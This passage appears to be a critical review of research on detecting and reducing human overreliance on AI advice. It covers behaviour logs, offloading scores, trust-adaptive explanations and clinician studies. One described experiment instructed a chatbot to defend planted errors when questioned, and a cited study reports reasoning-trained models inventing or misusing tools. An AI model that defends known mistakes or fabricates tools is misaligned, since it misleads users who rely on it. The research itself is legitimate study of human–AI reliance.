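A selective system would also need a way to tell doubtful suggestions from safe ones. Without one, it would have to treat every suggestion in this experiment as having the same 25% chance of being wrong. That is just above the lower threshold, so the system would force people to think on every question, for a gain of about one percentage point.

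## Detecting overreliance from clicks, copying and work handed over

A selective safeguard could use not only estimates of which AI answers are doubtful but also records of how often people copy the AI's text, how much they edit it and how much work they hand over. Such records roughly show how heavily someone relies on an AI. They don't yet show whether that reliance is a mistake, because people can copy right and wrong answers in the same way.

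### Why final answers are a poor signal in chat

Most of the experiments so far used outcome measures, which are based on people's final answers. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that these measures work badly for language models, because a conversation often has no single point at which the person accepts or rejects advice. Someone might ask a question, rephrase it, ask for a shorter version and keep half of it. By then the chatbot may have influenced how they see the problem as well as what they wrote. Asking people for their own answer first doesn't solve this, since the method assumes researchers can separate the person's contribution from the AI's.

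A reply can also contain many claims, and people may accept some and reject others. Suppose a language model argues for one of two options, and the person agrees with the argument but chooses the other option. A measure that checks only whether the person chose the option the model argued for would record no reliance, although the argument may have affected how they weighed the choice.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's text people keep, how that changes over a conversation, and whether people open sources or ask follow-up questions. When there is no right answer to compare with, they propose judging reliance by whether people achieve their goal, which for some advice could mean checking weeks later. Overreliance would then mean relying on the model and not achieving the goal.

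That definition seems too broad, because it would count someone as overrelying if they followed sound advice on a job application and lost to a stronger candidate. The matching definition of underreliance avoids this problem by applying only when relying on the model would have worked. Overreliance should likewise apply only when the person would have done better by relying less.

Process measures are based on how people work, and software can collect them while there is still time to prevent an error. But copying a paragraph isn't a mistake in itself, so researchers have to test these measures on tasks where they know which answers are wrong.

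### A chatbot that defended its mistakes

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 77 people from two universities. Participants worked in a browser with the task on one side and a chatbot based on GPT-4 on the other. The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's instructions and told it to defend them if anyone asked. Participants had 15 minutes for each task, except the ranking task, for which they had 15 minutes with the chatbot and another 15 without it.

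| | Ranking survival items | Summarising an article | Planning a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | Summarise a 700-word science article about sneezing | Collect details for a visit to Copenhagen |
| Planted errors | A wrong ranking, with reasons | 11 altered facts | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices |
| How people could check | Common sense | Reading the article | Searching the web |
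| Overreliance score | How much worse the person's ranking was with the chatbot than without it | Share of the 11 errors in the summary | Share of the 20 errors in the plan |
| Usable logs | 62 | 70 | 60 |

In the moon scenario, the chatbot ranked a portable heater first and the oxygen tanks eighth, while the experts ranked the oxygen first and the heater 13th. On the 12 items that counted towards the score, the chatbot's ranking was off by about six places on average, compared with about five for a random ranking. Participants did worse with the chatbot than without it in both scenarios.

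The ranking score is close to a measure of overreliance in the strict sense, because it compares each person's work with and without AI. If two people copy the chatbot's ranking exactly, the one who did better alone gets the higher overreliance score, since that person had more to lose. The comparison is imperfect because each person ranked items for the moon in one round and the desert in the other. Liu and colleagues dropped three items from each scenario's scoring to make the difficulty similar. They also rescaled the results so that the least affected participant scored 0 and the most affected scored 1, so a score of 0 doesn't mean the chatbot did no harm.

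The other two scores depend partly on how much people asked and wrote. In the trip task, the chatbot gave false details when participants asked about the relevant topic. Someone who asked about three attractions would have seen fewer errors than someone who asked about ten, and could have scored lower without checking anything. GPT-4 was also used to find the errors that remained in each plan, so any it missed would have lowered the score too.

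### From clicks to clusters

To connect these scores with behaviour, Liu and colleagues processed the logs in six steps:

1. *Record the actions.* A browser extension logged mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deleting and pauses of more than three seconds. It also logged whether each action took place on the task page or the chatbot page.
2. *Cut the session into windows.* The researchers used six window lengths, from 10 to 60 seconds, and started a new window every second. Each window received the person's overreliance score for the whole task.
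3. *Compress each window.* They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reduce data to a short code from which it can reconstruct the original. It turned each window into 64 numbers, so that windows with similar actions had similar numbers.
4. *Group similar windows.* A clustering algorithm found 154 groups across the three tasks and six window lengths.
5. *Check the groups on test data.* The researchers kept a cluster if its average overreliance score differed by less than 0.15 between the training data and separate test data, and if a statistical test found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. This left 54 clusters.
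6. *Look for high and low scores.* Of those 54, 18 had overreliance scores significantly above or below the rest of the data. The other 36 did not.

The researchers then examined the 20 most typical windows in each of these clusters and described the behaviour by hand. They also read participants' two-sentence accounts of how they had used the chatbot.

### The five patterns

The table summarises what they found. It gives both participant counts where the paper's text and its own summary table differ.

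| Pattern | Task | People with high overreliance | People with low overreliance | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text | 32 or 36 |
| Reading the task first | Article and trip | Pattern not found | Scrolled through the task page early on, with pauses | 22 for the article, 11 or 13 for the trip |
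| Returning to the chatbot | Ranking | Switched pages three or four times in 10 seconds, checking the chatbot before each choice | Read the chatbot's answer, then ranked a series of items without going back | 24 or 25 |
| Rough or precise editing | Article | Scrolled quickly to an obvious place and copied or pasted a long passage | Clicked on particular places to type and delete | 34 or 36 |
| Hesitating before a prompt | Ranking | Paused on the task page, then typed and deleted text in the chat | Pattern not found | 9 |

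Most of these patterns are unsurprising, because people who read the task first and edit the chatbot's text have more chances to notice an error. One participant with low overreliance described starting with an outline and editing the chatbot's responses to fit it. Another asked the chatbot what conditions were like on the moon and used the information to produce a ranking. Several participants with high overreliance asked for the finished ranking and mostly kept it.

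Reading the task first was a less consistent sign of low overreliance than the table suggests. When the researchers analyzed the article task in 40- or 50-second windows, this behavior appeared only in low-overreliance clusters. In shorter windows, it also appeared in clusters whose scores were no different from the rest.

Participants who showed the hesitation pattern did question the chatbot. Their messages included "But there is no air on the moon?", a good objection because the chatbot ranked matches third and matches need air to burn. These participants still had high overreliance scores. One wrote, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me."

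Liu and colleagues suggest that people like this noticed a possible error but failed to consult another source. But the ranking task was meant to rely on common sense, without outside information, so the main check available was to question the chatbot, which had been instructed to defend its mistakes. If the chatbot had admitted errors when challenged, the same pause and question could have led to the right answer, and hesitation would have been a sign of low overreliance. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that real models often stick to wrong answers, but also mention that models can wrongly back down when challenged.

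### Detecting reliance or overreliance?

The study's overreliance scores count mistakes but not what people gained from correct information. In the article task, the chatbot's summary mixed 11 altered facts with accurate ones, and only the altered facts affected the score. The link between copying and overreliance is therefore partly automatic, because anyone who pasted the whole summary without editing it also kept its errors.

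The patterns may therefore identify people who use a lot of the chatbot's text, whether or not it is right. To detect overreliance, a pattern would have to be more common when people accept wrong information than when they accept correct information. The experiment could have tested this by checking whether, within a single summary, people read or edited the altered sentences differently from the accurate ones. The analysis can't make that comparison because it uses only one score per person per task.

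Using one score for a whole task also makes it unclear when overreliance happened. A 15-minute session contains 841 overlapping 60-second windows, all with the same score. A minute spent carefully checking an admission price gets the same score as one spent pasting a paragraph of false details. A cluster can show what people who kept many errors did at some point, but not what they were doing when they accepted an error. That might help identify people who need support, but not when to give it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't capture changes in overreliance during a task.

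The check on test data is weaker than it sounds, because failing to find a significant difference between two sets of scores doesn't show that they are similar, especially when a cluster is small and the test has little chance of detecting a difference. The requirement that the averages differ by less than 0.15 is more useful, but a cluster can meet it without being linked to overreliance, as 36 of the 54 did. The check also needs different people in the training and test data, because if windows from one person appear in both, their scores will match automatically. Liu and colleagues held out one participant at a time when they validated the autoencoders, but they don't explain how they divided the data for the clusters.

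Of the 54 clusters, 18 were high or low, far more than the three or so that chance would produce if every test were independent. But consecutive 60-second windows from the same person share 59 seconds of behaviour. If the tests treated each window as a separate observation, as the description suggests, differences would have reached significance too easily.

Only the ranking task measured what people could do without AI. The researchers deliberately made the other tasks hard to finish in 15 minutes without the chatbot. They also told participants to use it and warned that anyone who didn't take the experiment seriously might be paid less. Someone who pasted a mostly accurate summary may have submitted a better one than they could have written alone in that time. Each error they kept was overreliance in the loose sense, but using the chatbot may still have been the best choice for the task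 as a whole.

Liu and colleagues also note that time pressure, low motivation or unfamiliarity with the subject could produce the same behaviour. A log doesn't show whether someone copied a paragraph because they trusted the chatbot or because they had two minutes left, or how hard they thought before copying it. The researchers interpret frequent copying as fast, intuitive thinking and careful editing as slow thinking, partly on the basis of participants' own accounts. But those accounts are weak independent evidence, because they were short, participants wrote them after the task, and the researchers coded them with categories based partly on the patterns they had already identified.

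None of the five patterns appeared in all three tasks, so a warning based on frequent page switching might work for a ranking exercise but fail for a summary. Liu and colleagues propose using the patterns to trigger interventions, but they say they have too little data to build a predictive model. The study therefore doesn't estimate how many cases of overreliance such a system would catch or how often it would interrupt people unnecessarily.

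### Counting the work that AI saves

Another process measure estimates how much of a job someone hands over, rather than examining individual clicks. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) starts with a recording of a person's screen, clicks and typing. A language model turns the recording into a list of steps, such as writing a function or testing a button. Another model identifies the steps that involved AI and estimates how an average person would have done each one alone.

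If the person's actual work took *n* steps and the estimated version without AI would take *m*, then

Offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

Suppose a programmer completes a job in 100 steps, ten of them with AI. If each of those ten would take six steps without AI, the whole job would take 90 + 60 = 150 steps. The score is the share of those 150 steps that the AI saved, which is 50/150, or 0.33.

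The result depends heavily on how the language model imagines the work being done without AI. In one of the study's examples, a developer accepted the AI's changes to make a web page fit a phone screen. The model replaced that step with nine, including running tests and writing a description of the change. A careful developer might do all nine, but this one might have skipped the tests even without AI.

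The researchers asked 20 participants to judge whether estimated steps from their own work were reasonable. About 85% of the ratings were at least 3 out of 5, the neutral midpoint, and just over 60% were 4 or 5. The score also stayed similar when the researchers reworded some of the steps or used a different language model to make the estimates. The results were consistent, but the models could still make the same mistakes about how people work.

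### The test on 40 developers

Liu and colleagues treated time pressure as a possible confounder, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues used it to test their measure of reliance. They expected people with less time to rely more on AI, so a good measure should give those people higher scores.

Forty experienced freelance developers were hired to build one of four small web applications, such as a break timer or a recipe finder, using any AI tools they liked. Half had a one-hour limit and half had four hours. The table gives the average for each group.

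| | One hour | Four hours | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Steps done with AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
| Code attributed to AI | 15.2% | 5.2% | 0.072 |
| Self-reported cognitive load | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

The groups also did not differ significantly in the number of interactions with AI or the share of time spent using it. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their score detects a change in reliance that the usual measures miss.

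The comparison favours the offloading score less than that suggests, because the share of steps done with AI also distinguished the groups and doesn't require any imagined work. The researchers reported that share as a description of the data and left it out of their comparison of measures.

A rough calculation shows how much that simpler measure explains. If *s* is the share of steps done with AI and each would take *k* steps without it, the offloading score is

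*s*(*k* − 1) / (1 + *s*(*k* − 1))

For the four-hour group, *s* is 0.097 and the score is 0.308, which implies that each AI-assisted step replaced about 5.6 human ones. If each AI-assisted step replaced the same number in the one-hour group, that group's share of 0.164 would give a score of about 0.43, close to the actual 0.451. Most of the difference between the two scores could therefore come from how often AI was involved, even if it saved the same amount of work each time. This estimate is approximate because it uses group averages.

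The share of code attributed to AI also rose, from 5.2% to 15.2%. With 20 people in each group, a result that narrowly misses statistical significance isn't good evidence that the measure failed. Self-reported cognitive load is a poor comparison because a short deadline makes a job more demanding and handing work to AI makes it less demanding, so the two effects could cancel out.

The groups also used AI for almost the same number of steps, an average of 17 with the one-hour limit and 18 with the four-hour limit. People with more time took more steps of their own, an average of 157 compared with 132. If someone uses AI to build an application and then spends an extra hour testing it by hand, their offloading score falls even though they handed over the same amount of work. The testing may reduce overreliance, but the score would also fall if they spent the hour changing the application's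 colours.

The test assumes that time pressure increases reliance, which may not be true everywhere. A time limit did not increase reliance in Shaw and Nave's reasoning experiment, but Padmakumar and colleagues cite several studies in which time pressure did. Programming may resemble the tasks in those studies more than a short reasoning problem does.

Language models sorted each recorded interaction by what the developer did next. With a one-hour limit, developers directly reused the AI's output in 25.6% of interactions, compared with 11.9% with a four-hour limit. They rejected it in 15.6% of interactions with the one-hour limit and 22.8% with the four-hour limit. "Rejected" means that the recording showed no clear sign of the developer using the output, so this category could include ideas they remembered and used later.

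### Why handing over work isn't necessarily overreliance

The offloading score doesn't depend on whether the AI was right. Two developers could hand over the same job and get the same score, even if one received working code and the other accepted a serious bug. A third developer who wrote nearly everything alone but accepted one insecure function from the AI would have a low score despite having overrelied.

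A high score isn't necessarily bad, so Padmakumar and colleagues tried to identify when it becomes a problem. They focused on whether developers understood their code, because those who don't may struggle to maintain it. After finishing, participants answered ten questions about their own application, such as how it stored data, and a language model graded the answers against the code.

People who offloaded more tended to understand their code slightly less, but with 40 people the correlation of −0.145 was too weak to distinguish from zero. The researchers set aside about 30% of participants, who had moderate-to-high offloading scores and good understanding. Among the rest, the correlation was −0.440. But the researchers chose whom to exclude after looking at the results, and removing people who don't fit a downward trend makes it look stronger. The second correlation is a reason to run another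 study, but it can't support a general threshold for overreliance.

The people in that group may still have used AI differently. Five of the 11 who answered the survey question said they had used it for features they didn't know how to build. One described going back and forth with the AI while planning, to avoid following only one line of thought. Handing over work can help someone learn, so a safeguard that responded to the offloading score alone could interrupt useful help.

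In the group with high offloading and poor understanding, developers said in four of seven survey responses that they could have done the work alone but used AI out of habit or to save time. In interviews, some people didn't know their application had certain features. That might matter much more in software they had to maintain than in a small application they would never open again.

Low offloading scores also had more than one explanation. The researchers interviewed two people who had used AI little, and both said they hadn't known how to use it effectively. When they saw other ways of working, they said they would have used it more. Two interviews can't show how common this is, but they illustrate why a low score doesn't prove good judgment.

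### Measuring influence on writing

Researchers can also compare a finished text with what the AI suggested. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) asked 47 people to complete an analytical and a creative writing task about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. They measured how similar each text was to the suggestion in words, structure, meaning and sentiment. Two texts about the same story will be somewhat similar anyway, so they used the texts written without seeing the suggestion as a baseline. Similarity in meaning was 0.642 for the unaided texts and 0.676 for the assisted ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The other three measures rose more clearly, with word overlap increasing from 0.093 to 0.108 and the sentiment score from 0.040 to 0.092. The effects were larger in the analytical task, where the AI gave a complete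 answer, than in the creative one, where it gave bullet points. That fits the idea that people borrow more from finished text, but the tasks also differed in other ways. Welzel and Vincent call this borrowing "adoption" and distinguish it from overreliance, because they had checked the suggestions for accuracy beforehand and a participant could copy every word without accepting a wrong answer.

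## Intervening only where overreliance is likely

Even a fairly inaccurate detector of overreliance could save people much of the time they would spend checking every answer. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the user would accept 8 of those 10. Checking an answer takes one minute, and checking catches half of the errors the user would otherwise accept. The table compares checking every answer with checking only those flagged by one of two detectors. Both detectors flag 6 of the 8 errors the user would accept, but one flags more of the other 92 answers.

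| | Minutes of checking | Errors stopped | Minutes per error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 100 | 4 | 25 |
| Detector flags 20% of the other answers | about 24 | 3 | about 8 |
| Detector flags 50% of the other answers | 52 | 3 | about 17 |

Using either detector takes less of the user's time per error stopped than checking every answer, but it lets one more error through. With the better detector, the user would have to check another 76 answers to stop that error, so checking everything makes sense only if preventing an error is worth more than 76 minutes of the user's time. With the worse detector, the threshold is 48 minutes.

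A detector reduces the time spent per error only if it flags a larger share of the errors people would accept than of other answers. If it flagged 75% of both, the time per error would be 25 minutes, the same as with no detector.

### Two things to predict

To flag only the answers where overreliance is likely, a system must predict both that the AI is wrong and that this user will accept the error. Behaviour logs are relevant only to the second prediction.

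Suppose the user in the example would also accept 85 of the 90 right answers. A system that perfectly predicted acceptance would flag 93 answers and take about 23 minutes per error stopped, hardly better than checking everything. One that perfectly predicted the AI's mistakes would flag 10 and take 2.5 minutes per error.

Knowing the user helps more when people differ a lot in how often they accept wrong answers. If one colleague would accept all 10 wrong answers and another only two, checking everything would take 20 minutes per error prevented for the trusting colleague and 100 for the sceptical one. It would make sense to concentrate the checks on the trusting colleague, but most of them would still be spent on right answers.

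### Adapting to trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) used people's trust in an AI to decide when to intervene. For each of 30 questions, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. The AI was right 71% of the time, except in a version of the science task where it was overconfident and right 64% of the time.

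In a preliminary study, Srinivasan and Thomason found that people's trust in the AI predicted what they did on the next question. When the AI's wrong diagnosis differed from their own, doctors switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected correct diagnoses 68% of the time when trust was low and 40% otherwise. Across the tasks, the correlation between trust and overreliance ranged from 0.50 to 0.78. These correlations are based on the average at each trust level, so trust would predict any single decision much less well.

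They set the thresholds from these results:

| Trust rating | What the adaptive system showed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The AI's answer, with a short explanation supporting it |
| 5 to 8 | The AI's answer and confidence only |
| 9 or 10 | The AI's answer, with one or two reasons it might be wrong |

GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The researchers first tested the two kinds of explanation separately. For each kind, they compared people who saw the explanations only at the relevant trust level with people who always saw them and people who never did. Each group had either 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

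When trust was low, showing users supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13–31% and improved accuracy by 10–19%, compared with no intervention. When trust was high, showing them reasons for doubt reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. In a further experiment, combining the two led to higher accuracy than using either alone.

Showing explanations on every question worked less well than showing them selectively. Supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy when they always appeared. Reasons for doubt helped less when shown every time than when shown occasionally, and with the overconfident AI, showing them every time left highly trusting people worse off than no intervention did. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may read explanations less closely when they always appear. If so, selective intervention could work better and also give people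 less to read.

The evidence for that advantage is limited. The significance tests compare the adaptive system with no intervention, not with the constant explanations, and cover only moments of low or high trust. The explanations could also have changed who reported low or high trust. If a supporting explanation raises some people's trust, those who still report low trust are no longer comparable with the low-trust people in the group that saw no explanations.

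Another experiment tested a forced pause, which is closer to the 2021 proposal for adaptive forcing. When trust was high, laypeople had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer before giving their own. This reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. A 10-second "AI is thinking" message did not help when trust was low. No group had to pause on every question, so the experiment doesn't show how the benefit of a selective pause compares with that of a blanket one.

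Adapting the explanations to users' trust also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a study with 30 people per group. It reduced overreliance when trust was high from 56.4% to 42.4%, and underreliance when trust was low from 65.1% to 44.4%.

All these systems relied on participants to report their trust after every question, which few people would tolerate at work. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction history. None had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting either high or low trust. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases that are flagged, so a method could score 0.5 if half its flags were false and it missed half the real cases. At least four of the methods used information about whether the AI's earlier answers had been right, which an everyday assistant usually doesn't have.

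Even a perfect measure of trust would predict only whether the user will accept the advice, not whether the advice is correct. So a doctor who reports a trust level of 9 gets reasons to doubt the AI's correct diagnoses as well as its wrong ones.

### People who consistently overrely

A person's tendency to overrely on AI may be steadier than their trust, which can change with each answer. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) studied this tendency in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicines to fictional aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers counted accepting an inferior or wrong recommendation as overreliance.

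In the main experiment (316 participants), some people saw the AI's advice immediately, some answered before seeing it, and some got a random mix that included puzzles with no advice. Some also had a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. The countdown increased overreliance among people who saw the advice immediately (p = 0.008), unlike the time limit in Shaw and Nave's experiment. An earlier experiment, in which 159 people alternated between timed and untimed puzzles, found no significant increase (p = 0.13).

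Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice from the start overrelied on it more than those who answered before seeing it, but they were faster and about equally accurate. Requiring everyone to answer first would have slowed them down without measurably improving accuracy.

Swaroop and colleagues then split participants into a half that overrelied more and a half that overrelied less. A person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten. The paper reports a test statistic rather than an accuracy rate, but if the groups were equal in size, the statistic implies that about two thirds of people stayed in the same group, compared with half by chance. So the tendency is fairly stable, but classifying people this way would be wrong about one time in three.

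A system that intervenes only where overreliance is likely would also need to know when the AI had been wrong. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using probe questions, which contain planted errors. In its first experiment (147 participants), two probes identified overreliers with 92% accuracy. Adding response times, overall reliance on the AI or personality scores did not improve the prediction.

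The 92% is probably too optimistic. The paper's introduction says the probes predict behaviour on later questions, but its methods section identifies overreliers using all the questions in the first half of the session, including the probes. At the pace participants worked, they would have seen only about five or six pieces of bad advice in that half, so the two probes were a substantial part of the behaviour they were used to predict.

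The second experiment (526 participants) used two probes to classify people after about six minutes, then adjusted their help accordingly. Overreliers saw the AI's advice only when the AI was "certain". Everyone else saw the advice immediately on most puzzles, including those where the AI was "uncertain". The table shows people's accuracy minus the AI's, in percentage points, and their average time per puzzle.

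| | Overreliers | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised help | +3 (32.5 seconds) | +5 (50.6 seconds) |
| Help meant for the other group | −3 (37.5 seconds) | +8 (39.8 seconds) |
| Advice always shown immediately | −3 (31.0 seconds) | +9 (43.5 seconds) |
| Random mix | −10 (39.1 seconds) | +9 (48.6 seconds) |

Personalised help made overreliers significantly more accurate than any alternative did. It did not measurably change the other participants' accuracy, but it made them slower than when they always saw the advice. Across all participants, the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

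The gain for overreliers also depended on information that real systems lack. The researchers defined the AI as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong, so the system could hide every wrong recommendation from overreliers. A real AI is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high, and hiding its uncertain answers would not remove these errors.

The table also suggests that classifying people added little. If everyone had received the help designed for overreliers, the results for each group suggest that overreliers would still have scored 3 points above the AI, while the others would have scored 8 points above it instead of 5 and taken about 11 seconds less per puzzle. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but there is no sign that identifying overreliers worked better than hiding wrong advice from everyone.

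### Learning which kind of help to give

A system can also choose the form of help without trying to detect overreliance. Buçinca, who led the meal-planning study, took this approach with other colleagues in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Reinforcement learning finds which action earns the most reward in each situation. "Offline" means the system learns from existing records, so researchers can inspect its choices before anyone uses it.

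The researchers collected data from 142 people who prescribed exercise with randomly chosen kinds of help. The system could offer a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on request, or no help. It chose among these based on the AI's uncertainty, an estimate of what the person knew about the topic, and the person's need for cognition. One version was designed to help people answer correctly on the current task, another to help them answer later questions correctly without AI, and a third to do both.

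In two experiments with 316 and 964 people, the version that aimed for immediate accuracy led to significantly more accurate decisions than fixed forms of help, random help or the version that aimed for learning. In some cases, people using it outperformed both the AI and people working alone. The learning version taught people more than the accuracy version only among those with a low need for cognition, and only in the first experiment.

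This is stronger evidence for adapting help than for detecting overreliance, because the signals came from the AI, a questionnaire and estimated knowledge, not from clicks or copying. The comparisons don't separate the value of knowing the person from the value of knowing when the AI is uncertain, because no version aimed for accuracy using the AI's uncertainty alone. People with a high need for cognition were more than twice as likely to ask for optional help as people with a low one, so many users may get no advice if they have to press a button to see it.

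*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* presents a tool that tries several forms of support with each new person and learns which work best for them. Srinivasan and Thomason object that this approach assumes people will keep responding to a form of support in the same way, although their experience with it can change how much they trust it.

Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, use people's declared expertise to decide when to intervene. When the user profile described a computing expert, language models added cautions to 3% of answers about computing and 100% of answers about medicine and law. When it described a literature specialist, the models added cautions to 100% of the computing answers. Yang and Ma measured how often the models intervened, but not whether the cautions improved anyone's decisions. In subjects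 outside a user's field, this is still a blanket intervention, which people may learn to ignore.

### How people respond to being monitored

The opening calculation relies on people behaving the same way whether or not a detector is running. That seems unlikely, because someone who knows that a system flags doubtful answers may assume that unflagged answers are safe. They would then be more likely to accept the errors the detector misses than if there were no detector.

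Removing safeguards for people classed as careful may also make them less careful. In the alien puzzles, people who were not classed as overreliers went on to accept 41% of the AI's wrong recommendations if they had received the personalised help, compared with 18% if they had received a random mix. Swaroop and colleagues think the random mix gave people time to learn to verify the advice, while the personalised system switched them to mostly immediate advice too soon.

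Withholding advice can also make people rely on it more when it appears. In the 2023 experiment, people without time pressure who saw immediate advice on only some puzzles accepted more of its errors than people who saw it on every puzzle. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect and did not find it under time pressure.

People may also learn to avoid whatever triggers an intervention. If pasting an unedited paragraph brings up a warning, a user can change a few words or retype the text. Someone who works out that a trust rating of 9 causes a 10-second wait can report 8. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that measures of how carefully people supervise AI are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. For example, a reviewer judged on time spent per decision can leave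 the window open and do something else. These workarounds also give the system misleading data about who needs help.

Logging also intrudes on privacy, because a record detailed enough to show hesitation or copying also shows how fast someone works, when they take breaks and what they type and delete. Mitchell and colleagues describe such monitoring as workplace surveillance and point out that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate performance. That risk gives employees another reason to work in ways that look good in the log. An employer could reduce the risk by keeping only a temporary estimate of whether to intervene and deleting the underlying record, but employees would have to trust the employer to do so.

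Planted errors need far less data than continuous logging, and they measure directly whether a person accepts wrong advice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed ones to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But planting errors means giving people bad advice, so an organisation would have to make sure nobody acted on it. It also takes time from people who check carefully. A missed planted error shows that someone may need help, but it doesn't identify which of the AI's real answers are wrong.

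### Will people adapt on their own?

One objection to all these systems is that people will learn without them how far to trust AI, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. Designers would then be building permanent safeguards, with their drawbacks, for a temporary problem.

Mitchell and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision), give three replies. First, they argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions, which requires following a plan as it unfolds. Second, they cite users' reports of struggling to stay attentive and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Third, they argue that AI is changing too fast for people to catch up, and that some improvements make errors worse. One study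 they cite found that training models to reason better also made them more likely to invent tools or misuse real ones.

The difference between reading a page and authorising an action is a good reason not to expect people to adapt to agents in the same way, but it applies less to someone who asks a chatbot a factual question. Reports of poor attention are consistent with the objection, because they show that people have a problem now but not whether it will last. The speed of change is the strongest of the three replies, because what people learn about one model's mistakes may not apply to the next. Rapid change is also a problem for detectors, since one trained on how people used last year's model may not detect overreliance on this year's.

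Adapting also requires finding out that an answer was wrong. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who got incentives and immediate feedback rejected more wrong advice, and everyone in the *Adjust for Trust* studies saw the right answer after each question. Outside an experiment, someone who accepts a plausible error may never find out, and then each undetected mistake looks like another reason to trust the AI.

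## Clinicians, wrong advice and too many warnings

A detector of overreliance has to balance two failures, and medicine has evidence on both. In experiments, doctors accept wrong advice from AI even after training in how to evaluate it. In many hospitals, they also dismiss most of the automatic warnings they get when prescribing drugs, often with good reason.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

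*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered critical evaluation of their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

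| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If these averages cover all six cases and the errors did harm only in the three altered cases, the effect on those three was about twice as large. For first-choice diagnoses, the unadjusted gap of 14 points would then mean a drop of about 29 points on the altered cases.

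Not all of that drop is overreliance in the strict sense. No group worked without ChatGPT, so a physician who ignored the wrong advice could still score lower than one who received good advice. The trial also can't show whether the course helped. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that every participant had taken the course. The result shows only that 20 hours of training didn't prevent the problem.

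A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a safeguard. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional ChatGPT-5.1 advice, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour. The rating averaged the ratings of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9) than those who didn't.

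The traffic light is close to the selective intervention that earlier sections considered, because it directs attention to particular answers. But the trial may make the method look better than it is, because the three models only had to detect mistakes that someone had planted. When a language model gets a hard case wrong by itself, other models may make the same mistake and give the wrong answer a green light. The trial also tested the two cues together, so it doesn't show how much the traffic light contributed.

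### Radiologists and experience

In the best-known earlier study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps determine what happens to the patient next. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

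| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied accuracy on the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column shows joint accuracy, calculated with the earlier formula. The suggestions were right on 70% of the 40 mammograms, so someone who accepted every suggestion would have been 70% accurate. Only the very experienced radiologists did about as well as that. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that they had more than 15 years' experience on average. When the suggestion was right, all three groups still chose another category about a fifth of the time.

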